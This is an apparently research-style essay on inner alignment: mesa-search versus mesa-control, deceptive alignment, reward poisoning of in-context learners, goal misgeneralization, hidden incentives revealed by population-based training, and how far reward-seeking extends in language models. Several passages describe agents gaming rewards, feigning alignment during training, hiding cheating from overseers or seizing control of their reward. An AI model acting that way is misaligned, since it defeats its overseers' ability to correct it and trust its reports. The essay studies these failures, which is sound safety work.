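Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer excludes many things. Their own example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. *Selection vs Control*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that the definition covers only what the post calls selection processes and leaves out control processes. A thermostat is a simple controller that switches a heater on or off by comparing the temperature with a setting, without considering alternatives. In trained models, the two kinds of process are called *mesa-search*, which compares options internally before acting, and *mesa-control*, which steers towards an outcome by reacting to what happens.

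The best strategy for the 0.8/0.2 bandit is mesa-control, since it only keeps a count and checks its sign. The second premise is true by definition for a model that searches, but we learn little from it if most trained models are controllers. Even humans might not meet the strict definition, because the brain presumably has no separate part that encodes an objective for the rest to maximize.

Whether this makes the argument less worrying depends on what a controller can do. A thermostat can't form a strategy, and a controller without a model of the world can't foresee the results of an action it hasn't tried. But a guided rocket is also a controller, and it can hit the wrong target very accurately. A learned RL algorithm is more flexible than a thermostat or a rocket because it can adopt new behaviour by trial and error.

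A controller that learns from rewards can game them only after it comes across an exploit by accident, whereas a model that searches and has information about how the reward is computed could use the exploit at the first opportunity.

One could also infer an objective from behaviour alone, by finding a reward that the agent's actions would maximize. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and point out that every object has one. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An inferred objective is useful only if it also predicts what the agent does in new situations.

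### Why good results don't settle the objective

The third premise can be written as two nested maximizations:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{outer}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big].$$

A model with weights θ selects the policy π_θ that scores best on its internal objective, O_inner. The outer loop selects the weights whose policy scores best on the outer reward, O_outer. The internal objective affects the outer loop's selection only through the policy, so two objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score.

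Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds after each press. The outer reward is for light, and in training there is no other way to turn on the lamp. A model that maximizes light and a model that maximizes presses will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward is evidence that it is for light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on and not when the button is pressed. But both models receive the same reward, so the outer loop does not select for the one that maximizes light.

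Two objectives that score equally well in training aren't necessarily equally likely to be learned, because training also favours solutions that are simple or that it can reach early. Hubinger and colleagues think this often favours the proxy, a substitute goal that went along with reward in training. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who wants to avoid pain knows at once that it is bad. A network with limited computing power likewise benefits from a goal that is easy to measure.

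Designers can respond by varying the training tasks until the proxies fail. In the lamp example, disconnecting the button in some episodes would be enough. Hubinger and colleagues expect this approach to become very hard for complicated goals, because the designer needs situations that distinguish the intended objective from every objective that is easier to learn. If objectives that take fewer bits to describe are easier to learn, the number of these easier objectives grows exponentially with the complexity of the intended one.

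The tasks in meta-RL have different rewards, so an agent with one fixed goal would do badly on most of them. This is a further reason to doubt that the agent learns a goal that ignores the reward.

### Goals in the weights and goals in the input

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for a model to take in the outer reward, a distinction they credit to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An **internalized** objective is one that the outer loop has put in the weights. If every DoorKey layout in training rewarded the agent for reaching a green square, the weights might encode green squares as the goal, and the agent would head for one even without a reward input. A **modelled** objective comes from the agent's input. If each layout rewarded a different colour, the agent would have to find out during its lifetime which colour earned reward.

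Internalized and modelled goals each have advantages for the outer loop. An internalized goal saves time because the agent doesn't have to work out what to do. A modelled goal takes up less space in the weights because the environment supplies part of the information.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a modelled goal can enter the agent's decisions. In corrigible alignment, the agent's objective points to whatever goal its model of the task identifies, as if the weights contained the instruction "pursue whatever this task rewards". In deceptive alignment, the agent has some other objective and pursues the outer reward only so that training won't change that objective. In their example, the agent's own goal is corner B of a grid, while the outer reward is for corner A. Training lasts two episodes, and three more follow. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces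 its goal and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in all three later ones.

Deceptive alignment requires an agent to have an objective that extends across changes to its own weights, to know what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end. A network with 48 memory units that plays bandits presumably meets none of these conditions. It can still learn to infer a goal from its rewards, because the outer loop trains it to do that directly.

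### The reward side-channel test

Evan Hubinger proposed a test for internalized and modelled goals in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. The experimenter trains an RL agent that, like RL², has a memory and sees its previous reward. At test time, the experimenter alters the observed reward and measures how far the agent keeps optimizing the original reward rather than switching to the new one.

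| Behaviour after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The agent still earns the original reward and ignores the new one | An internalized goal |
| The agent does badly on both rewards | An internalized goal, with the altered input disturbing the network |
| The agent earns the new reward and stops earning the original | A modelled goal |

A mixed result is also possible, so the proposal includes two agents for comparison. One never sees its reward, so its behaviour shows how well an agent can do with a goal held only in its weights. The other sees in advance the reward that each available action would bring, so it can do well in the short term just by picking the action with the highest reward. Hubinger also suggests adding noise to the observed reward, or passing it through a random network, to find out how easy the signal must be to read before an agent relies on it.

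The test doesn't distinguish corrigible from deceptive modelling, because both kinds of agent use information about the reward and may act on it in the same way. Applying the test to a bandit reveals a second limit.

If an agent that plays the 0.8/0.2 bandit optimally observes inverted rewards, 0 for every win and 1 for every loss, it learns to prefer the wrong arm. Its first pull still earns an average true reward of 0.5. After that pull, it prefers the wrong arm with probability 0.8, so the second pull earns 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 on average. The third pull earns the same, but the agent then becomes more confident in its mistake, and the average falls to 0.21 by the tenth pull.

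| Average true reward over 100 pulls | Honest rewards | Inverted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| Bayes-optimal strategy | 79.2 | 20.8 |

The optimal strategy does worse than the simple rule once the rewards are inverted, because it exploits the misleading rewards more effectively. Its observed rewards still total 79.2 on average, so its input contains no sign of the inversion.

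This agent has a modelled goal according to the table of outcomes, but the result could hardly have been different. The weights can't store which arm is good, so the observed reward is the agent's only information about it. An agent that uses the reward only as a clue to the better arm makes the same pulls as one that pursues high numbers in its input. The test is more informative on a single task with a fixed goal, where the agent could have learned to act without the reward input.

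A bandit task with a second source of information could distinguish an agent that uses observed rewards only as clues to the good arm from one that pursues them as a goal. Suppose a lamp always lights up beside the good arm in training. At test time, the lamp lights up beside the left arm, which is still the good one, but the observed rewards are inverted. An agent that uses rewards only as clues, and trusts the lamp more, will keep pulling left. An agent that pursues high observed rewards will switch to the right arm once it sees that they come from there. The evidence would still be imperfect, because an agent that uses rewards only as clues might also switch if it concluded from a run of zeros that the lamp was broken.

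### Poisoned rewards

A recent experiment comes close to the inverted bandit. An attacker can influence an in-context learner by altering its rewards at test time, without touching its weights, whereas doing this to an ordinary trained policy has no effect. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies such attacks on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). During training, DPT receives a record of actions and rewards from a task and learns to predict the best action for that task, which an oracle supplies. On a new task, it builds its own record as it acts.

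The main experiments used bandits with five arms. Each arm's true mean reward lay between 0 and 1, and individual rewards had a standard deviation of 0.3 around that mean. On each of 500 pulls, an attacker had a 40 percent chance of adding an arm-specific amount to the reward the agent saw. The attacker was itself a learner, trained with RL to minimize the agent's true reward, with a penalty for changes that were too large.

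Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a more robust version of DPT, which learned at the same time as a population of attackers. The attackers corrupted the record, but the oracle still supplied the truly best arm. The researchers measured regret, the true reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Regret over 500 pulls | Honest rewards | Attackers trained against that method |
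|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| DPT trained with attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| A version of UCB designed to resist corruption | 15.8 | 82.5 |

Training with attackers removed most of the damage and only slightly worsened performance when the rewards were uncorrupted. The researchers attribute this partly to the network having learned which tasks are plausible. For instance, an observed reward of 2.5 is almost certainly false if the true averages never exceed 1. The protection was partly specific to the attacks used in training. Against attackers that adapted to the agent's past choices, the robust version's regret rose to 88.1. A version trained against adaptive attackers limited it to 37.1, but had a regret of 21.3 with uncorrupted rewards.

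The pattern also held in a 5-by-5 gridworld with two goals, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 2. Plain DPT earned 306.8 per episode with uncorrupted rewards and 143.5 under attack. The version trained with attackers earned 267.4 and 242.2, respectively.

These results show that false rewards can make an in-context learner choose badly, but not that the learner pursues reward. DPT was trained only to identify the best action, not to maximize reward. Thompson sampling, a short statistical procedure that nobody would say wants reward, did worse than DPT. In both cases, the corrupted rewards led to wrong estimates of which arm was best.

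The robust version also fits the view that these learners treat reward as evidence, since it learned in training to rely less on a signal that was sometimes false. No experiment let an agent choose between a high observed reward and a high true reward when it could tell them apart, and none let an agent cause the corruption. The experiments therefore can't show whether an in-context learner would tamper with its own rewards.

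### A fixed proxy

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even when the training reward is correct, which distinguishes it from exploiting a faulty reward.

The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

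These networks had no memory, and a reaction such as "keep moving right" would be enough to make them fail in this way, without any search. Hubinger and colleagues' conclusion can therefore hold for models that don't meet the first premise of their argument.

The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a network has one objective. In CoinRun, the agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which predicts future reward, learned different proxies. The actor learned to move right, while the critic valued a particular location. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's predictions would have misjudged its behaviour.

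A fixed proxy can also persist in an agent that observes its reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers then paired the agent with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, although it could observe that it was receiving negative rewards. A good learner would have used those rewards to stop following and start exploring. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, had already reported that the agent repeats an incorrect path even after the bot has gone.

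This is the opposite of the inverted bandit, because the observed rewards were accurate and the agent didn't act on them. The agent had to get the order of the spheres from its surroundings, but training had fixed its method of finding it, which was to follow the bot. An agent can therefore learn in context and still have an internalized proxy for the thing it learns about.

Predicting which proxy an agent will learn has been harder than showing that it learns one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in 8-by-8 mazes, with a reward of 1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Each agent had a different training sequence, with either one goal object throughout or a second object after the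 first. They then tested every agent in 276 kinds of environment, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which one it reached first over 100 episodes. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly, given that nothing in the training had required consistent preferences between pairs of objects. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess player's rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. They correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

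The agent's preferences depended on its training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. When the goals shared a feature, its value grew and the new feature gained less. For example, if an agent already heads for red things, training it to reach a red cross teaches it less about crosses. The order of the stages could change what the agent ended up pursuing.

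Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has a few hidden variables, which change during training in whatever way would raise the reward. It predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy, including for types of training they hadn't used to fit it.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these experiments, but colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. An agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Both results fit the third premise, because the training reward doesn't determine which feature the agent will follow. They also show that details such as the network and the images help determine which one it follows.

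Consistent preferences are weak evidence of an internal objective. The scores summarize behaviour, and a network could produce them without comparing plans, by reacting more strongly to crosses than to rings.

### Three different failures

A DoorKey agent can fail in three ways that look similar to an observer who sees only that it misses the goal square. In the table, "actual reward" means the number the training program would count.

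| Failure | Example in DoorKey | Observed reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a corrupted reward | An attacker makes wall bumps show up as 1, and the agent keeps bumping the wall | High | Low |
| Pursuing a proxy | The goal was always in one corner in training, and the agent goes there after it has moved | Low | Low |
| Gaming a reward | The program pays for opening doors, and the agent opens and closes the same door | High | High |

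The agent at the wall has a false belief about the task and would do well if the signal were accurate. The agent in the corner receives accurate rewards but pursues something else. Only the agent at the door scores well on the reward the designer wrote.

These failures need different remedies. A designer can protect the reward signal, or train the agent to distrust it, as Sasnauskas and colleagues did. More varied layouts make the agent less likely to pursue the proxy, as randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. Neither remedy would stop the agent from swinging the door, and more varied layouts might even teach it to find doors faster. The designer would have to change the reward so that the agent no longer has a reason to swing the door.

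These categories overlap in some cases. An agent that follows a corrupted reward is wireheading if it corrupted the signal itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The goal "make the reward signal high" fits training as well as the intended goal does, but the two goals lead to different behavior once the agent can control the signal.

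For language models, the answer may depend on how raters would have scored a response that never came up in training. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* considers a model that answers a question when it perhaps should have declined. The model has misgeneralized if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, but if they would have marked the refusal down, it did what its faulty reward encouraged.

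Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that sweeps a dusty floor, scatters the dust and sweeps again, so that it appears to be farming a reward. If the designer rewarded each sweep, the robot is gaming the reward. But if the designer rewarded clean floors, the robot may have learned to value sweeping because sweeping had always left them clean. In that case it is pursuing a proxy, and its behavior is correct by its own objective. Letting the robot scatter dust while training continues could distinguish the two cases. Training would tend to remove the habit if the reward were for clean floors and strengthen it if the reward were for sweeping.

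## How an outer loop can reveal incentives hidden from the inner loop

Training strengthens a habit only if the habit improves a score that the training uses. With two loops there can be two such scores, and a habit that lowers a learner's reward in the inner loop may still help the learner survive in the outer one. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in very small experiments, an early version of which appeared in a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. When they added an outer loop and left the reward unchanged, the learners often did something they had almost never done without the outer loop.

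Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news recommender whose owner measures how accurately it predicts users' clicks. Accuracy can rise because the predictions improve or because the users become easier to predict, for instance if people with unusual tastes give up on the site. The paper calls the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts. But a recommender that drives away its hard-to-predict users raises its accuracy by changing the task it was given.

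### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. A present incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would adopt the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from it otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it adopts the behaviour.

An article recommender scored on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to drive away unpredictable users. A training method that corrects each prediction separately hides this incentive, because the correction doesn't depend on who visits the site next week. An outer loop that compares several recommenders after a month can reveal it, since the ones that lost their unpredictable users will have higher accuracy. Even then, a recommender might not act on this incentive, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive these users away.

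An experimenter who sees no bad behaviour can't tell whether the incentive is hidden or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, so a recommender with no incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident. The researchers often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the system for keeping tastes fixed, because people should be able to change their minds after reading a good argument.

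### How population-based training works

The outer loop in most of the experiments is population-based training (PBT). After every T steps of the learners' inner loops, a period called the interval, it does the following:

1. It measures the performance of each learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, including both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate.
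3. It makes small random changes to everyone's settings, but not to their weights.

Many outer loops choose only the settings, so they influence behaviour indirectly. PBT also copies the weights many times in one training run, so whatever a successful learner does can spread through the population. In the unit tests, the performance measure was only the reward (or the negative of the error) on the last step of the interval.

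### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner receives no input and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both numbers are random with an average of 0. The variance of y₂ is always 1, while y₁ has variance σ² when a hidden state s is 1 and is exactly 0 when s is 0. The next state is 0 if the learner's current prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

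If the predictions are ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, the expected squared error at one step, summed over both targets, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}]=\hat y_1^{\,2}+s\,\sigma^2+\hat y_2^{\,2}+1 .$$

In either state, the learner minimizes its error at this step by predicting 0 for both. Moving ŷ₂ to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current error and removes σ² from the next one. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average error of σ² + 1, and one that keeps ŷ₂ just above 0.5 has an average error of about 1.25, so the distortion lowers the average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, for example, the average error falls from 2 to about 1.25.

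The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on the current error. The state was fixed before the learner made its prediction, so σ² doesn't appear in the gradient for ŷ₂. Only the term ŷ₂² contributes, and it pulls the prediction back to 0. A learner passes the test if its prediction stays at 0.

### A game against one's past self

The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the agent's own previous move replaces the other player's move.

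| Reward | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that cooperates with probability p averages −(1 − p)/2.

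The agent can't observe its last move, and its whole policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner loop is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with a discount factor of 0 so that only the immediate reward counts. The researchers were testing whether a learner stays short-sighted, or "myopic", so they wanted it to defect and counted cooperation as a failure. A myopic learner has no reason to manipulate its future inputs, because doing so gains it nothing now.

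REINFORCE teaches the agent to defect. Having cooperated on the last step adds 1 to the reward, whichever move the agent makes now. Under a fixed policy, the current move is drawn independently of the last one, so this bonus reinforces both moves equally and cancels out on average. The only remaining difference between the moves is the extra 0.5 for defecting.

### What changed when PBT was added

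Learners without an outer loop almost never failed either test, but learners trained with PBT often failed both, even though they had the same reward and the same short-sighted inner loop.

Failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 and 1,000 learners, and as the interval between rounds of copying became shorter. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that favours the future, which PBT then copies. A shorter interval means more rounds of copying for the same amount of inner training, which discourages favouring the future. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, reported better results with larger populations on Atari games, so enlarging the population purely to improve performance can also reveal a hidden incentive.

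The learners failed even with an interval of 1, when PBT compares them after every step, so PBT's longer period cannot be the full explanation. It could explain failures at longer intervals, because cooperation lowers reward on the first step and raises it from the second. An outer loop that waits a few steps before comparing learners should therefore favour cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues explain this by the correlation between an agent's successive moves. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the last step too, because nearly the same policy produced both moves. On any single step, an agent that cooperates 90 percent of the time earns −0.05 on average, while one that cooperates 10 percent of the time earns −0.45. The inner loop favors defection because it compares two moves by the same agent, whereas PBT compares two agents, each with its own past, and so favors the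 cooperator on average.

The paper illustrates this with five learners that have no inner loop and an interval of 1. All five cooperate until learner A suddenly switches to defecting. With five learners, PBT replaces one per round.

| Round | A's reward | B's reward | Reward of the other three | What PBT does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Copies A onto B, which becomes a defector |
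| 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Copies B onto A, which stays a defector |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A |
| 4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator onto A again |
| 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Copies a cooperator onto B |

The researchers trace only the first two rounds and conclude that the cycle repeats, which would confine defection to two learners. If their rules are applied for more rounds, as in the table, defection dies out. However, the same rules work against cooperation when it is rare. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 in its first round, the lowest reward of all, and PBT replaces it at once. Cooperation survives only if it is reasonably common at the start or a cooperator is lucky, which may be another reason the size of the population mattered.

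Two control experiments separated the explanations. In one, the researchers replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of rewards over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as one would expect if the longer period were the whole cause. (An outer loop can also make a learner too short-sighted, if it measures the results too early.)

The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the value of each move and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. Here the estimate was the average reward the move had earned so far, and the agent picked at random 10 percent of the time. Three of five runs ended with 80 to 90 percent cooperation, even though the discount factor was 0.

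The agent can alternate between cooperating and defecting. When it mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 0.5 and raises its estimate of the reward for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, but then it plays against its own defections and earns −0.5 each time. The estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the runs where this happened, both estimates hovered around −0.07. In the runs that passed the test, the agent settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, so it had no reason to switch.

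*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a general result, proved by Bell and colleagues, about environments in which the reward depends directly on the agent's policy. Learners that rely on estimated values can't settle on a policy if another action looks better while they follow it. In this game, defecting always looks 0.5 better, so such learners can't settle on steady cooperation. This fits the agent's repeated switching.

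Q-learning fails less easily than three failures in five runs suggest. Only 10 runs failed in a larger set of 30 that included those five. The researchers also had to give the agent a false memory of having defected and earned −0.5, and to start it as if it had just cooperated. Without an initialization of this kind, it always learned to defect. However, the failures persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

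### The simulated recommender

The unit tests contain almost nothing except the incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in that type of article grows. The recommender is a small neural network that learns from each click to predict the next one. In the PBT condition, 20 recommenders trained side by side, and every ten steps PBT replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate.

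The researchers designed this simulation so that the audience shifts whatever the recommender does. Even without PBT, a single type of user usually took over after a few hundred steps. The researchers tested whether PBT would increase the shift, and it did. Over 20 trials, accuracy rose faster with PBT, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more in total.

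Faster learning could explain part of this, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals. The comparison is imperfect because a more uniform audience itself raises accuracy. The results held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests did.

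This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide, but it is closer to reward hacking. A player that cooperates with its future self harms nobody, but when a recommender scores well because its audience has narrowed, its accuracy no longer measures what it was meant to, which is how well the recommender serves the people who came to the site.

### Context swapping

The researchers' remedy is to rotate N learners through N copies of the environment, moving each one to the next copy after every step. If N is larger than the number of steps between PBT comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

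In the game, swapping means that a learner that cooperates loses 0.5, and the next learner to arrive gets the benefit of 1. Under PBT the two learners are rivals, so cooperating lowers a learner's rank both by reducing its own reward and by raising its rival's. Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without PBT. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. No Q-learning run with swapping ended with mostly cooperation.

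Swapping the copies between audiences didn't work for the recommender. The audiences start out the same but soon drift apart, and a good prediction for one is then a bad one for another. Swapping mostly slowed learning without PBT, and with PBT it made no significant difference to the shift. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company with one real audience would have to divide its users into groups that never interact, and then stop those groups from drifting apart.

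### Who is gaming the reward?

Selection by the outer loop is enough to explain the agent's behaviour in the game, and the baseline runs confirm this, because the behaviour almost never appeared without PBT. The agent can't be planning for the future, since its policy is a single number, with no prediction of later rewards and no search. It is therefore far from being a mesa-optimizer. PBT doesn't plan either, since it only ranks learners and copies them. Krueger and colleagues describe the correlation as a piece of reasoning ("If I'm cooperating, then I was probably cooperating on the last time-step"), but they mean this informally.

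Some AI safety researchers would say that the designer chose the wrong outer loop and that nothing has gone wrong inside the learner. PBT favours learners that have a high reward at the end of an interval, and cooperators have one, so the designer got what PBT selects for. They would call it an inner failure if a learner sacrificed reward for the future even though nothing in its training favoured doing so.

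This classification seems right, but it makes the problem sound easier to spot than it is. With an interval of 1, PBT measures the reward on a single step, which is also what the inner loop maximizes. A designer who checked both scores would see that neither includes rewards from later steps. But what a training process selects for depends on every step that copies, discards or changes weights, because those steps determine which weights survive.

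A training scheme with no long-term score could randomize an agent's weights whenever the agent fails an episode and otherwise leave them unchanged. If it runs for long enough, the weights that last will tend to be those that make later episodes easier to pass. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the goal, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the agent reaches it.

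### Reward beyond the current episode

The learners in these experiments were tiny, and the work was published in 2020. Researchers have since taken up the related question of whether a language model that came to pursue reward through reinforcement learning would seek it only in the current episode or in later ones as well.

How an outer loop reveals hidden incentives depends partly on what counts as an episode. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a unit that developers find natural, such as one conversation, from the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The two can differ. For example, someone might call the prediction of one word an episode, but training also rewards a transformer for computing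 things that help with later words. Carlsmith cites the game against one's past self as evidence that an outer loop or an unusual learning algorithm can lengthen the incentivized episode without anyone intending it.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied PBT itself to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They trained eight copies of a model in parallel by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as logic puzzles and everyday jobs in simulated apps. At each evaluation, a copy that had fallen far enough behind received the weights of a stronger one. The population did better than eight independent runs with the same computing budget on all four benchmarks.

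These experiments probably don't reveal a hidden incentive like the one in the game. A model's answer to one logic puzzle has no effect on the next puzzle, so there is no future advantage to gain. That would change if the same outer loop trained models that kept notes between tasks, worked on a shared codebase or learned from the same users for weeks.

Without population-based training (PBT), most reinforcement learning resembles the inner loop of the game. If helping a later episode reduces reward in the current one, training discourages the model from doing so. This is the main reason to expect a model to pursue only current reward, but it applies only if training contains such conflicts. If every episode is isolated, a model that pursues only current reward and one that pursues reward for all its future copies behave identically, so training does not directly favor either.

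Other influences might then determine whether a model seeks reward beyond its current episode. Language models learn from text that usually describes a model as a single entity with one name, so a model might come to count the rewards of all its copies as its own. On the other hand, reasoning about later episodes takes effort and earns no reward, so training might discourage it.

More interaction between episodes would make the conflict more common. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a single transcript. Suppose a model does a coding task and then, for a separate reward, has to report whether it cheated. A model that seeks only the reward for its report will admit to cheating if honesty is rewarded. A model that aims to have future copies keep using the exploit might stay silent and lose the reward, and training would then weaken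 that motive. Training might instead teach the model to hide the motive until training ends, which would be a form of deceptive alignment.

Redwood Research argues that a model which cares only about its current reward is fairly easy to catch. If it is offered control of its own reward in an isolated test, it should accept, even if that means the developers never release the model. It also has little reason to cover up another copy's misbehaviour. If the episode is short, it has too little time to do anything as ambitious as seizing power. Much of this no longer holds if the model treats its whole deployment as one episode.

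Developers can act as an outer loop when they test their models, drop the ones that behave badly and build on the rest. Carlsmith thinks this selection is generally too weak, compared with gradient descent, to have much effect on how far ahead a model's goals reach. Redwood Research takes it more seriously. If developers keep removing models that openly grab reward, they may end up with models that care about being selected and give up reward to avoid notice. The results from the game give Carlsmith's view some support, since PBT needed large populations and frequent copying to overcome a short-sighted inner loop, whereas companies compare few models and do so rarely. But if a motive doesn't lower the model's reward in ordinary training, gradient descent won't remove it, and weak selection might be enough to establish it.

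Some safety proposals rely on keeping models short-sighted. *MONA* (2025) gives an agent's actions no credit for later rewards and relies on an overseer's approval of each action for foresight. The agent therefore has no incentive to prepare an exploit over several steps, though it could still gain by misleading the overseer. The unit tests suggest that developers should be cautious about training many such agents and keeping the ones with the best final results. That selection could favour multi-step exploits again, even though no single agent's training rewarded them.

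There is still little direct evidence about how far into the future any concern with reward extends in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's tendency to side with what it believes the grader wants trended upward during reinforcement learning. This measures whether the model follows the grader, but not why. A follow-up post, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, says that current models probably try to please the grader as an end in itself, but that the results would look the same if they did so for some further purpose. It proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over the model's long-term goals and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

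That would reveal an ulterior motive, but not necessarily a wish for reward in later episodes. A more direct test would use the structure of the game. The experimenter would offer the model an action that lowers its score on the current task but raises another copy's score on the next one, and make sure that the model understands the tradeoff. A model that pursues only current reward should refuse. One that accepts might just be helpful by habit, so the experimenter would also need a version in which the action helps the next copy do better work without raising that copy's score.

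## Learned optimizers and agents that rewrite their own code

Population-based training copies whole learners. Other outer loops produce an update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. An update rule is smaller than a whole learner and easier to reuse, and a good one can train agents that didn't exist when the outer loop ran. The rule doesn't act in the environment, so it can't repeatedly collect a reward there, but it can still do well on the score it was optimized for and be useless for its intended task.

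### What the outer loop can learn

Ordinary training repeats one line,

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\nabla L(w),$$

where w stands for the network's weights, L is a loss (a number that training tries to lower) and α is the step size. In a *learned optimizer*, the loss stays as it was, and a small network reads the gradient and puts out the change to make. In a *learned loss function*, the outer loop replaces L itself.

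*Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) learns a loss function for reinforcement learning. Its outer loop makes many slightly altered copies of the loss, trains a policy on each, and moves the loss's parameters towards the copies whose policies ranked best. It can't simply differentiate, because no formula links those parameters to the return of the trained policy. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the learned losses generalized better than MAML on several simulated robot tasks, but worked only for a small family of tasks at a time.

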